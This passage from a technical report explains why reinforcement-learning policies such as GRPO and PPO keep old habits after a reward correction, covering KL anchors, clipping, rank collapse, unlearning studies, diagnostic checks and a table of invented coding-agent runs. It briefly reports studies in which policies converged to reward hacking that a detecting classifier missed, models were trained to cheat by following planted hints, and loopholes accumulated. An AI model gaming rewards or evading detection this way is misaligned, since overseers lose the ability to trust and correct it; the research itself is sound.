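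GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, but a decision token still supplies only one of the hundreds of KL terms in a response. This doesn't show that the penalty constrains decisions less, because the decision also supplies only one of the hundreds of terms in the reward's gradient. The balance between advantage and penalty is therefore the same at any single token. Tokens also diverge from the reference model by different amounts. Moving one decision from 99% in the reference model to even odds adds 1.6 nats of divergence, as much as 1,600 content tokens that diverge by 0.001 nats each. For a near-certain habit, the decision's KL term can be the largest in the response.

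The experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on multiplication problems, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On three-digit by six-digit problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning got 90% right and the supervised model got 49%. As the problems got harder, the first model kept rejecting about 40 to 60% of its wrong answers, while the supervised model almost stopped rejecting its own. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning improves decisions, but it doesn't support the claim about the anchor, because the experiments don't compare stronger and weaker KL penalties.

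### Two attempts to remove what the reference model has

In 2026, two groups used GRPO to make language models stop giving information about famous people. They removed knowledge the models had acquired before reinforcement learning, not behaviour that an earlier reward had built up, so the results are only indirect evidence about instrumental habits. But the experiments do test GRPO on something that the original model does almost every time.

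*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) introduces a method called PURGE. For each person the model was meant to forget facts about, GPT-4 helped compile a list of up to 50 revealing names and terms. A response gets a reward of 1 if it contains none of them and 0 otherwise. The main experiments trained Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and measured how much its answers still overlapped with those facts.

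| Test (lower means more forgotten) | Original model | PURGE | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in blanks | 0.483 | 0.428 | 0.296 |
| Answering questions | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.257 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.601 | 0.481 | 0.369 |

PURGE removed some of the knowledge but far less than NPO, a method that trains directly on examples of what to forget. However, PURGE used a much smaller set of text to define its target, and its scores on related facts stayed close to the original model's. The final policy was only about 0.05 nats from the original. The published algorithm resets the reference model at every outer iteration, so the reference moves with the policy. The hyperparameter table covers only the comparison methods and omits PURGE's β, the weight on the KL penalty, so it is hard to say how much the penalty limited the policy's change.

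Zaradoukas and colleagues also prove that the probability of forbidden answers shrinks towards zero at a steady rate, assuming that every update lowers the probability of every forbidden answer by a fixed fraction. GRPO doesn't guarantee this, because a group of only forbidden answers produces no reward gradient. They attribute the leakage that remains in practice to finite groups, the KL penalty and noisy rewards, and this explanation seems a better guide to GRPO's behaviour than the proof.

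Their sample outputs also illustrate that a penalty does little to determine what replaces the penalized behavior. Asked for Stephen King's first published novel, the original model answered *Carrie*, and the trained one answered *The Sun Also Rises*, by Hemingway.

Balbastre and colleagues ran the more informative study, because they recorded when GRPO had anything to learn from. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to forget ten people, using groups of eight, ε = 0.2, β = 0.04 and a fixed reference model copied at the start of GRPO. They stopped training early if 5% of groups or fewer showed any difference in reward during the first pass through the data. With a two-valued reward, about 5% of groups of eight would show a difference if the policy produced the alternative response about 0.6% of the time.

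One of their four rewards gave full marks for a useful answer about the broader topic that revealed nothing about the person. Starting from the original models, training with this reward began to make progress for five of the ten people at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion, one at 3 billion and none at 7 billion. In trial runs of the two larger models with a simpler reward, groups of 16 and 32 answers didn't solve the problem. These early failures happened because good answers were too rare. The anchor to the reference model can't explain them, since it exerts no pull on a policy that still equals that model.

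The remedy was a short round of supervised training on examples of good answers. The training ended once more than 10% of sampled answers earned full marks. At that rate, over half of all groups of eight contain at least one such answer. GRPO then learned from all four rewards at every model size.

The supervised round did little by itself. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the median share of held-out answers that leaked information from 100% to 97.5%. GRPO with the broad-topic reward then lowered it to 1.7%. The supervised round made the policy give good answers slightly more often, which was enough for the reward to reinforce them. But the reference model was copied from the policy after that round, so it also gave good answers more often. The study can't separate the benefit of sampling more good answers from the benefit of staying close to a better reference model.

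What replaced the leaks depended on the reward. A reward only for avoiding the listed terms led the two smallest models to refuse or evade about 98% of held-out prompts. Adding a bonus for not refusing restored useful answers, but between 31% and 58% of answers then leaked.

These leakage figures come from one training run per person and setting, with decoding that always picks the most likely token. Balbastre and colleagues warn that a model can pass such a test and still leak when its answers are sampled at random. In a single choice between two options, for example, this decoding would never reveal a habit with a 40% probability. An engineer checking whether a habit has gone should sample many responses at the temperature the agent will use.

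## Deciding how tight the limits should be

Limiting how fast a policy follows changed values can be useful, because value estimates are noisy and a policy that reacted fully to each new one would often be acting on errors. Tight limits make sense when those errors cancel over time or when nobody has checked the values yet. Looser limits are better once someone has verified a correction, especially if the old behavior does a lot of harm.

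### What averaging gains and costs

Suppose re-running the tests is truly worth 0.05 less than editing straight away, and each round's estimate of that gap has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single round's estimate has the wrong sign about 40% of the time. Averaging 50 rounds reduces the standard deviation to 0.2/√50, or about 0.028, so the average has the wrong sign about 4% of the time.

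A policy whose log-odds are a running sum of past values does this averaging automatically. The step penalty λ determines how far the policy moves before the average is reliable. If an agent starts at even odds with λ = 0.05, the first round lowers the log-odds of the habit by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The habit therefore has about a one in six chance of ending up with a probability above 95%. The agent would then rarely try the alternative, so it would get little evidence to correct the mistake. With λ = 1, the first round hardly moves the policy.

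The next table adds a KL anchor with β = 0.05 and a reference model that gives the two options equal odds. The true gap flips from +0.05 to −0.05. The middle column is calculated without noise, and the last column shows the chance that, long after the flip, the policy favours the worse option in any one round.

| Step penalty λ | Rounds to reach even odds | Chance of favouring the worse option |
|---|---|---|
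| 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 7 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 6% |
| 1.95 | 28 | 1.3% |

The benefit of waiting depends on the size of the gap between the two options. If the gap were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the policy with λ = 0.45 would practically never favour the worse option, so slowing it further would help very little. Larger batches can replace some of the waiting. If the error comes from sampling, collecting 50 times as many samples of both options in one round reduces it as much as averaging over 50 rounds.

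### Errors that don't average out

Suppose a flawed reward model overrates re-runs by 0.1 in every round. The estimated gap is then +0.05 on average. The estimate has the wrong sign 60% of the time in a single round and 96% of the time when averaged over 50 rounds, so averaging makes the policy more likely to be wrong.

A tight limit can still help here, but only if someone is looking for the error. With λ = 0.95 and the anchor, a policy that had settled on the right option takes 14 rounds under the faulty values to become equally likely to choose the wrong one. An engineer who finds and fixes the fault in round 10 can therefore keep the wrong option from becoming the more likely choice. If nobody finds it until round 100, the tight limit has only delayed the damage by 14 rounds, and it delays the recovery by about as much unless the engineer restores an earlier checkpoint.

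### PPO and DQN under inverted rewards

Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) tested agents on changing rewards in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. The agents collected coloured items in a simulated world. A green item earned +1 and a red one −1, until the experimenters swapped the two values abruptly or gradually, over intervals of 100,000 or 1 million steps. Runs lasted 2 million steps, with five random seeds.

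PPO kept up well with the gradual swap over a million steps. It did worse when the swap was abrupt, and worst when abrupt swaps came every 100,000 steps. DQN (Deep Q-Network), the other method tested, broke down on all four schedules.

That result counts against the idea that step limits are the main obstacle to following changed values. DQN has no step limit, because it has no separate policy and acts directly on its action values. But it also trains on stored experience, in this case up to a million past steps, so after an abrupt swap at step 1 million, most of the stored rewards still have the old sign for the next 500,000 steps. By then DQN was also choosing a random action only 5% of the time. When Steinparz and colleagues shrank the store and restarted exploration at the moment of the swap, DQN recovered. This fix requires knowing when the reward changed, as someone who has just corrected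 it would.

Steinparz and colleagues suggest that the trust region may explain PPO's stability, but this is a guess because they used ε = 0.2 throughout. The same setting may also explain some of PPO's trouble with fast swaps. PPO collected 2,048 steps per batch, so the fast schedule allowed about 49 batches between swaps. With clipping, raising a probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes at least 47 batches. If the newly valuable actions had become that rare, clipping alone could use up nearly the whole interval, though the study doesn't report action probabilities.

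They also compared two ways of encouraging exploration. An entropy bonus of 0.01, like the one Christiano and colleagues used on most of their robot tasks, didn't significantly help PPO after the reward swaps. A curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, did help after abrupt swaps. They argue that acting more randomly helped little because the agent already knew how to collect items and only had to change which ones it collected.

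PPO failed completely when the experimenters swapped the colours of the items and the background, and it recovered as soon as they restored the original colours. Changing what the agent sees can therefore do more harm than changing its rewards.

### Wider clipping did not rescue PPO

*Local Guidance, Global Impact* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether PPO would adapt faster with looser clipping, using starpilot, a spaceship game from the Procgen collection. PPO learned each of three levels from scratch, but when it trained on them in sequence, its performance collapsed after it had learned the first.

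Widening the clipping range didn't prevent the collapse, and neither did widening it gradually during training. Periodically refreshing the network's weights to restore its capacity to learn improved performance on the first level but didn't prevent the collapse on later ones. Before the collapse, the policy's probability ratios fluctuated strongly and its gradients stayed large, so Liu and colleagues conclude that PPO was making many changes that together produced no useful learning.

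They then added penalties on the divergence from the policy that collected the batch, which gave mixed evidence for tighter limits. Penalties on the KL divergence from the new policy to the old and on the Pearson χ² divergence both improved performance over a sequence of ten levels. But in an ablation in the same study, three fixed KL coefficients and one that decayed linearly from 0.1 all ended in collapse on Procgen.

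Liu and colleagues don't reconcile the two results, which may differ because of how they weighted the penalties. In their robot and open-world experiments, they scaled the penalty with the size of the advantage and report that this worked better than a fixed coefficient. If they scaled the successful Procgen penalties the same way, the scaling might matter more than the choice of divergence. Until someone tests that, adding a KL penalty is not a dependable remedy.

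They mainly object that ordinary penalties pull harder towards the old policy the further the new policy moves from it, even when a distant policy is much better. Their replacement, Gaussian Trust Region Policy Optimization (GTR), uses the penalty ½(1 − exp(−(r − 1)²)), where r is the probability ratio. The table shows how strongly each penalty, with the same coefficient, pulls a sampled action's probability back down.

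| Probability ratio r | KL, new to old: r · ln r | Pearson χ²: r(r − 1) | Gaussian: r(r − 1) · exp(−(r − 1)²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 20 | about 0 |

The three are almost the same near a ratio of 1. The Gaussian pull peaks at a ratio of about 1.9 and then fades, so it no longer holds back an action that has become five times as likely. The full method averages the penalty over several recent versions of the policy, because the policy that collected the batch becomes a poor comparison after many passes over the same data.

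GTR learned faster and reached higher scores than PPO on sequences of robot tasks, such as standing, then walking, then running. Its peak performance was up to 25% higher than strong baselines, averaged over three random seeds. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO for 500 steps and reported the best results with GTR on all four mathematics benchmarks. The reward didn't change during that experiment, and they didn't test larger language models.

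GTR doesn't let a rare good action become likely much faster, though. It keeps PPO's clip, so at ε = 0.2 a rewarded action still loses its gradient once its ratio passes 1.2. In the single-penalty version with the advantage-scaled coefficient, the penalty has already cancelled 96% of that gradient by then. If GTR helps a policy abandon a habit, it probably does so by making updates steadier or by not undoing large changes made by other updates. The coding agent would still need 22 batches at the upper clipping limit.

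### A better strategy that PPO found but didn't adopt

Liu and colleagues found the result closest to a persistent habit when they trained agents for a billion steps in Craftax, an open-world game in the style of Minecraft. The agents began with a cautious strategy based on mining. Learning to open chests gave them the resources to hunt dangerous monsters, which earned more reward. Agents trained with PPO learned to open chests early but kept mining, while those trained with GTR learned slightly later and then switched to hunting. Agents trained with SPO, which uses a Pearson-type penalty, never switched, although that kind of penalty had helped on Procgen.

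PPO's per-batch limit can hardly explain this by itself. A billion steps is about 15,000 batches of 65,536 steps, and even a very rare action needs only 47 batches at the clipping limit. The comparison is rough because hunting takes a long chain of actions, but the difference is large. PPO performed worse in Craftax when Liu and colleagues widened its clipping range. GTR reached the same final performance with the wider range but took longer to converge.

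There is decent evidence that widening the clip can fail, and that a policy can keep an inferior strategy for reasons other than its step limit. But clipping could still delay a correction. In Procgen, the levels changed and PPO collapsed, which is a different problem from an otherwise competent agent keeping one old behaviour. In Craftax, the rewards stayed the same, so mining kept its value and only brought less reward than hunting.

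### When the step limit stops holding

Clipping acts on each sampled action separately, so it works only if an update in one situation has little effect on the others. That condition fails when the network represents different situations in nearly the same way. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) show this in *No Representation, No Trust* with a toy network that represents each situation as a single number.

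Suppose that number is 1 in situation x and 3 in situation y, and the policy starts with probability 0.5 of taking an action that should be reinforced in both. At ε = 0.2, the samples from y stop contributing once the action's probability there passes 0.6. Its probability in x is then only about 0.53, so the samples from x keep contributing, and each resulting update also raises the probability in y. When the probability in x reaches 0.6, the probability in y is 0.77, a ratio of 1.54, which is above the clipping limit of 1.2.

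Moalla and colleagues tested for the same problem in full-sized experiments on Atari games and simulated robots. They measured the feature rank, the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the network's last hidden layer. The policy network's rank fell in five of six Atari games and seven of eight robot set-ups. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. Around the collapse, the probability ratios that were below the lower clipping limit averaged far below it, so clipping failed to limit changes to the policy when limits were most needed.

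More passes over each batch made the collapse happen sooner. In the collapsed runs, the network gave nearly the same, almost random, distribution of actions in every situation, and it had lost so much of its ability to learn that further training didn't repair it. A policy that collapses this way loses its old habits too, but that doesn't mean they have been corrected.

Moalla and colleagues reduced the problem with Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which penalises changes in the network's internal features between the policy that collected the batch and the updated one. With PFO, they no longer saw a collapse in the two Atari games where they tested it most closely. Sharing a network between actor and critic also helped in games with frequent rewards, but hurt in one with rare rewards. When they hid 90% of the rewards in a game where sharing had helped, sharing became harmful. Their networks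 were small and had no normalisation layers, so the collapse may be less common in modern networks.

Later results on the remedy are mixed. In *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025) changed the floor's friction or weakened the robot's joints during training, and ran each experiment 15 times. Their scores are average returns over all of training, so faster adaptation raises them.

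| Method | Changing friction | Weakened joints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2406 | 2133 |
| PFO | 2279 | 2184 |
| Critic that tracks its own uncertainty | 2658 | 2643 |
| The same critic, with an exploration bonus | 2908 | 2828 |

With changing friction, PFO did better than PPO on the four-legged robot and worse on the two-legged one. The larger gains came from a critic that estimates how uncertain its values are, and from a bonus that steers the agent towards uncertain actions. Akgül and colleagues changed the environment's dynamics but not the reward. Still, the result supports making the value estimates respond sooner as an alternative to loosening the limits.

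Something like rank collapse also happens in language models. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that a late layer in a web-browsing agent had a rank of 6.9 at the start of reinforcement learning, when the agent succeeded 20% of the time. The rank was 7.1 in a run where success improved to 42%, and 3.2 in a run where it fell to 12%. But a larger model's rank dropped to about two while its top predictions mostly stayed the same. A falling rank is therefore a reason to check the policy's behaviour, but it doesn't prove damage by itself.

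### What speaks for tight or loose limits

These studies report only total reward, success or collapse, so none of them measures an instrumental habit separately. The criteria below are therefore inferences from the formulas and from related experiments.

The best reason for a tight limit is that the values haven't been audited, provided the extra time is used to audit them. Without an audit, a tight step limit only delays the effect of a persistent error. A KL penalty that anchors the policy to a fixed reference policy also limits how far the error can eventually move it, so it offers some protection even if nobody finds the error.

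Noise is a weaker reason for a tight limit, because an engineer can often reduce it directly. For the coding agent, the engineer could try both options many times from saved states, as in TRPO's vine variant. This estimates the gap between them more accurately without slowing every other change in the policy. If such trials take too much time or compute, a tight limit averages out the noise over many small updates instead.

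Heavy reuse of data is also a reason to limit updates more tightly, but a smaller ε may not achieve this. *QUATRO* (2026) argues that clipping does not control samples whose ratios have already left the clipping range, which makes training sensitive to outdated data. Moalla and colleagues' results suggest making fewer passes over each batch. Taking only one gradient step per batch is risky, however, because clipping then has no effect, and GRPO collapsed without clipping in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* Training with a single step therefore needs another limit, such as a low learning rate or a KL penalty.

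The case for loosening depends on how likely the correction is to be right and on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that the correction is wrong. Let c be the cost per round of keeping the habit if the correction is right, and d the cost per round of having dropped the habit if it is wrong. A looser limit makes the change happen some number of rounds earlier in both cases, so it pays off on average if

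q · d < (1 − q) · c.

Suppose a needless re-run causes a loss of 0.05 per edit, while skipping a necessary one causes an average loss of 0.5. Loosening the limit is then worthwhile if the chance that the correction is wrong is below about 9%. If the habit of needless re-runs causes a loss of 0.5 instead, the threshold rises to 50%. The rule assumes that the engineer restores a checkpoint after discovering a mistake, and that the looser limit doesn't destabilise the run. The second assumption is less certain, because language model training collapsed in several of the experiments with weak limits or none.

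Verifying the correction removes only some of the uncertainty. Even if the new reward correctly penalises needless re-runs, the critic may still predict the old values, or a few lucky and unlucky samples may dominate each batch. It is worth checking the advantages that the algorithm computes for both options before loosening the limits. If they have the right sign on average in the situations where the habit occurs, there is much less need for a tight limit.

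Some recent methods try to set the limits automatically. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that a fixed clipping range is too strict when rewards are stable and too loose when they fluctuate, and adjusts the range to each batch's reward statistics. Taha M. (2026), in *Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO*, sets the clipping range for each sample from the action's probability and the size of its advantage. This method did best on one of three simple control tasks, a variant did best on another, and standard PPO remained competitive on the third.

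Statistics like these can detect noise but not a consistent mistake. A reward model that overrates re-runs by the same amount every time produces stable rewards, and a rule that loosens the limit when rewards are stable would let the policy follow that error faster. After a correction, the rewards may fluctuate more because the agent has begun to try something new, and the rule would then tighten the limit just as the agent starts to drop the old habit.

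## Finding out what is holding a habit in place

A tight limit is only one possible reason why the coding agent might still re-run its tests long after its engineers corrected the reward. The reward may still favour re-runs in some situations, or the agent may never try editing straight away. Clipping may be limiting each update, or the policy may have reached the end point set by the KL anchor. The network may also have stopped learning well, or be unable to drop the habit without losing something useful. These causes show different signs, so an engineer can often tell them apart before changing ε or β.

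The checks run roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Measure the habit on matched prompts and see whether its log-odds are still falling.
2. Compare the full reward of responses with and without the habit.
3. Count how often the alternative appears in the training data.
4. See whether clipping removes the gradient from the alternative's samples.
5. Compare the policy with the reference model in the same situations.
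6. If nothing has explained the habit yet, train a copy directly on examples of the alternative.

The individual checks follow from the formulas and from experiments on related problems. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on a real habit.

### Measure the behaviour, not the critic

Matched prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether the habit is useful. For the coding agent, both prompts could give the same task, one with fresh test results and the other with outdated ones. A successful correction lowers the habit rate when the results are fresh and leaves it unchanged when they are outdated.

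Sampling is a poor way to measure a near-certain habit. If the habit has a probability of 99.99%, 500 sampled responses have a 95% chance of containing no exception. A better measure is the habit's log-odds, z, computed from the probability that the policy gives to the alternative's tokens. A fall in the habit's probability from 99.995% to 99.5% is hard to see in samples, but it lowers z from 9.9 to 5.3, nearly halfway to even odds. If z is falling steadily, more training may be enough to change the habit.

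The engineer should also read some responses, because a lower habit rate doesn't show what replaced the habit. In the forgetting experiments by Balbastre and colleagues, the replacement was sometimes a blanket refusal.

PPO's critic estimates what each situation is worth, but it can mislead someone trying to find out what is holding a habit in place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) show why in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, where the only reward was a coin at the right-hand end of each level, next to a wall. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

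The critic had also learned the wrong thing, but its error differed from the policy's. Averaged over 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, so a prediction based on the critic would have been that the agent would stop there, but it went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

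A critic is therefore weak evidence about what the policy does now. But the CoinRun experiment tested generalisation to new levels without any training on them. Nobody corrected the critic, so the experiment can't show how long the mismatch between the critic and the policy would have lasted, or how quickly a policy follows a critic that has become accurate.

### Does the reward still pay for the habit?

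To check this, the engineer can try both options from saved states, as in TRPO's vine variant, and score the finished tasks with the complete reward, since another part of the reward may outweigh the new deduction. If the agent solves half its tasks, the difference between the two options has a standard error of about 0.022 after a thousand completions with each. A deduction of 0.05 is then barely distinguishable from noise, so smaller corrections need larger samples.

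The comparison should cover each type of prompt and each variant of the habit separately, because a penalty can reduce one variant and leave another. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) penalised reward hacking only where a classifier detected it, and the policies converged to a high rate of hacking that the classifier couldn't detect. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) used simulated environments that kept adding rules against known loopholes. New loopholes still accumulated over 100 iterations, because many of the rules blocked a visible form of the exploit and left its mechanism intact.

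The correction may also be sound but rarely apply during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), agents learned to collect apples and avoid monsters, using shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer tests after the monsters had gone, while agents trained on 100-step episodes stopped. If the coding agent's training prompts rarely include fresh test results, the corrected reward can rarely penalize a pointless re-run.

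A check that takes more compute is to use the corrected reward to train a new copy that never had the habit. If the copy picks up the habit, the corrected reward still reinforces it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran this kind of test and found that its repaired rewards generally worked for new policies. But in a glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The new copy should therefore train for about as long as the real run will.

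### Does the policy ever try the alternative?

With GRPO, the simplest warning sign is a high share of groups with equal rewards on prompts where the habit is pointless. A low share doesn't rule out the problem, however. If every response in a group re-runs the tests but only half solve the task, the rewards differ but provide no information about re-running. The engineer therefore needs to count the groups in which some responses re-run the tests and others don't.

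*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the experiments closest to correcting a habit. The researchers used supervised training to make language models cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. They then applied GRPO with groups of four, rewarding the true answer with +1 and the planted one with −1. The exploit rate was the share of questions on which a model switched to the planted answer when given the hint, counting only questions it answered correctly without the hint.

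| Qwen3-4B | Exploit rate | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|
| After learning to cheat | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| After GRPO alone | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| After brief supervised training, then GRPO | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| After supervised training alone | 3.9% | 47.4% |

He et al. attribute the failure of GRPO alone to a lack of contrast between responses. After the supervised warm-up, some responses already ignored the hint, so GRPO had different rewards to compare. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the cheating model still answered 9.7% of hinted questions correctly. If those answers were spread evenly, about a third of groups would have contained at least one, though those answers may have clustered on a few easy questions.

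GRPO alone also reduced accuracy on questions without hints, which a lack of signal alone wouldn't explain. The run may have been unstable as well as short of good samples, and counting mixed groups during training would help to separate the two causes. The habit can't have been very firmly fixed, because later training the damaged model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples lowered its exploit rate to 5.2%. On the larger GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO alone reduced the exploit rate from 70.3% to 6.6%.

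Avoidance habits are especially likely to keep an agent from trying the alternative. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added distorting terms to the reward of PPO agents in small grid worlds and later removed them. Agents that had received a bonus for repeatedly returning to a checkpoint stopped doing so once the bonus was gone. Agents that had learned to avoid a threat kept avoiding it, probably because an agent that stays away collects no evidence that the danger has passed. They recovered when training reintroduced the threat gradually. This is a single-author preprint about toy environments, though the checking habit resembles the coding agent's re-runs.

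A habit can also remove the conditions under which the alternative would earn more reward. One of Shah and colleagues' agents earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. It learned to chop so well that it usually cleared the whole area, and then earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and recovery became impossible, even though the reward was correct in both cases.

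### Is clipping or the anchor to blame?

The overall share of clipped samples shows little about how clipping affects a particular habit. The share varies widely between tasks. *KLip-PPO* (2026) reports that clipping removed the gradient from over half of each batch on a simulated humanoid robot, whereas in language models the rate is usually below 1%. It is more useful to measure clipping only on the tokens where the agent decides whether to re-run its tests, counting tokens with positive and negative advantages separately.

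If clipping removes samples of the alternative with positive advantages, the upper limit is slowing the correction. If it removes re-runs of the habit with negative advantages, the habit's probability has already fallen by a fifth within that batch, so the correction is fast. The rate at which z falls is a second check. While the alternative is rare, z falls by about 0.18 per batch if the alternative's probability rises by the full factor of 1.2 that the limit allows. If z falls by only 0.02 in batches that contain the alternative, something other than the upper limit is slowing the correction.

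To test whether the anchor is holding the habit in place, an engineer can run the reference model on the same prompts and compare habit rates. The corrected reward makes the alternative at least as good as the habit, so the anchored optimum can't have a higher habit rate than the reference model. If the policy follows the habit more often than the reference model does, the anchor is pulling the habit rate down and can't be what keeps the habit in place. This is a good first test, though it can be less reliable when situations share parameters.

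If the policy follows the habit less often than the reference and has stopped changing, the engineer can compare its log-odds, z, with the predicted end point, z_ref + Δ/β. A close match suggests that the anchor is holding the habit in place, provided that the alternative appears regularly in the data. If it doesn't, z may be flat because the gradient is tiny. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a trade-off near convergence, where making bad outputs rarer lowers the average return when that return includes the KL penalty.

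A KL average over whole responses can miss a large divergence at a single point. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with a penalty on its divergence from a simpler default policy that learned alongside it. On the Stroop task, the default policy learned to read colour words aloud. The divergence was largest when the agent had to override this default to name an ink colour that conflicted with the word. An engineer should likewise measure KL at the moment before an edit.

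The direction of the KL also matters. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the usual penalty, from policy to reference, penalizes the policy for outputs the reference finds unlikely, but not for abandoning other outputs the reference would produce. Suppose the reference re-runs its tests 90% of the time and otherwise edits straight away, while the policy re-runs them 99.99% of the time. The usual KL is only 0.10 nats, but the KL from reference to policy is 0.60 because the policy has almost stopped editing straight away. The usual KL can therefore be low even when the policy has nearly lost a behavior.

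A growing KL term in the loss is another warning sign. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that this term can increasingly dominate the loss during long training and shrink the updates. But the KL penalty is often harmless. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it from a GRPO run with Qwen3-1.7B raised average accuracy on mathematics tests from 53.4% to 54.0%.

### When looser limits change nothing

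Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, give the best reason not to blame the limits by default. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who studied random rewards.) They trained three small models on mathematics problems with GRPO and studied the hard ones, which the model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model found a correct answer at some point in training but still succeeded in fewer than 10% of 32 attempts at the end.

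To reduce noise, they ran each training set-up three times and kept only problems that were learnable in all three runs or unlearnable in all three. The table gives shares of the hard problems.

| Group of problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct answer during training | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

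In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the clipping rates for easy, learnable and unlearnable problems stayed close together throughout training. If the limits were responsible, clipping should have affected the unlearnable problems more than the others. Correct answers to the unlearnable problems were also about as likely under the reference model as correct answers to the rest. Chen and colleagues then trained one version with a higher upper clipping limit and another without the KL term. In both, the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained essentially as large as before.

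More good samples didn't help either. Replaying earlier successes, so that each group of eight contained exactly one correct answer, did not close the gap. Neither did training on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64. Even supervised training on 800 correct answers from a larger model, 200 of them to unlearnable problems, brought little or no improvement on the unlearnable problems, although the model improved on the others in that set.

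Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents these problems badly. The gradients from correct answers to these problems had little in common with the gradients from other training problems, and many of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. With longer training, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply, but performance on the validation problems fell at the same time.

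There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the researchers loosened the limits one at a time, so either limit alone may have been enough to block learning, though the similar clipping rates make that less likely. Second, a hard mathematics problem may need a skill that the model lacks, whereas the coding agent can already edit without re-running its tests, so habits may well be easier to change than these problems were to learn. Still, the study shows that behaviour can stay the same even with a correct reward, enough good samples and a looser limit. Similarly, wider clipping did not help PPO recover when Procgen levels changed.

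Supervised training on a copy is a useful last check because it separates the remaining explanations. In the cheating experiment, it lowered the exploit rate where GRPO had failed, without hurting accuracy. The network could therefore learn the alternative, and the problem lay in the reinforcement learning. Supervised training failed on the unlearnable problems, which suggests that the network itself was the obstacle there. If the coding agent's copy drops the habit but also solves fewer tasks, the habit is probably tied to something useful. A clearly negative similarity between the gradient that favours editing straight away and the gradient from successful tasks would support this.

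### Five invented runs of the coding agent

The readings below are invented. They describe five versions of the coding agent on prompts where a re-run is pointless and the agent always solves the task. The correction deducts 0.05 from the reward for a re-run. All five use groups of 16, ε = 0.2 and β = 0.02. To keep the end point simple, the GRPO used here has the corrected KL term and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

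| Invented reading | Still rewarded | Alternative not sampled | Step limit | Anchor's end point | Network or useful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit rate over ten updates | 97% → 97% | 99.99% → 99.99% | 99% → 94% | 89% → 89% | 90% → 90% |
| Reward with a re-run minus reward without | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Groups with equal rewards, at the end | 61% | 99.8% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
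| Alternative's positive-advantage samples clipped | none positive | none sampled | 95% | 1% | 2% |
| Habit rate in the reference | 92% | 20% | 20% | 99% | 20% |
| KL from policy to reference (nats) | 0.02 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Habit rate in a copy after supervised training | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% | 85% |

In the "still rewarded" run, an old reward model adds 0.07 for visible thoroughness, which outweighs the deduction. The policy re-runs its tests more often than the reference does, so the anchor pulls against the habit even though the KL is low, and loosening the anchor would strengthen the habit.

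The step-limit run is the only one that is clearly improving. Its log-odds fall by about 0.19 per update, almost exactly the pace the upper limit allows. The anchor run has settled at 89%, the level predicted when z_ref is 4.6 and the deduction divided by β is 2.5. A wider clipping range would not change that level.

A real run can have several causes at once. For example, after the engineer fixes a sampling problem, the upper clipping limit may still slow the rise in the alternative's probability. It makes sense to repeat the quick checks after each fix, and to test a changed limit on a short branch of the run before using it everywhere.

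### The experiment that is missing

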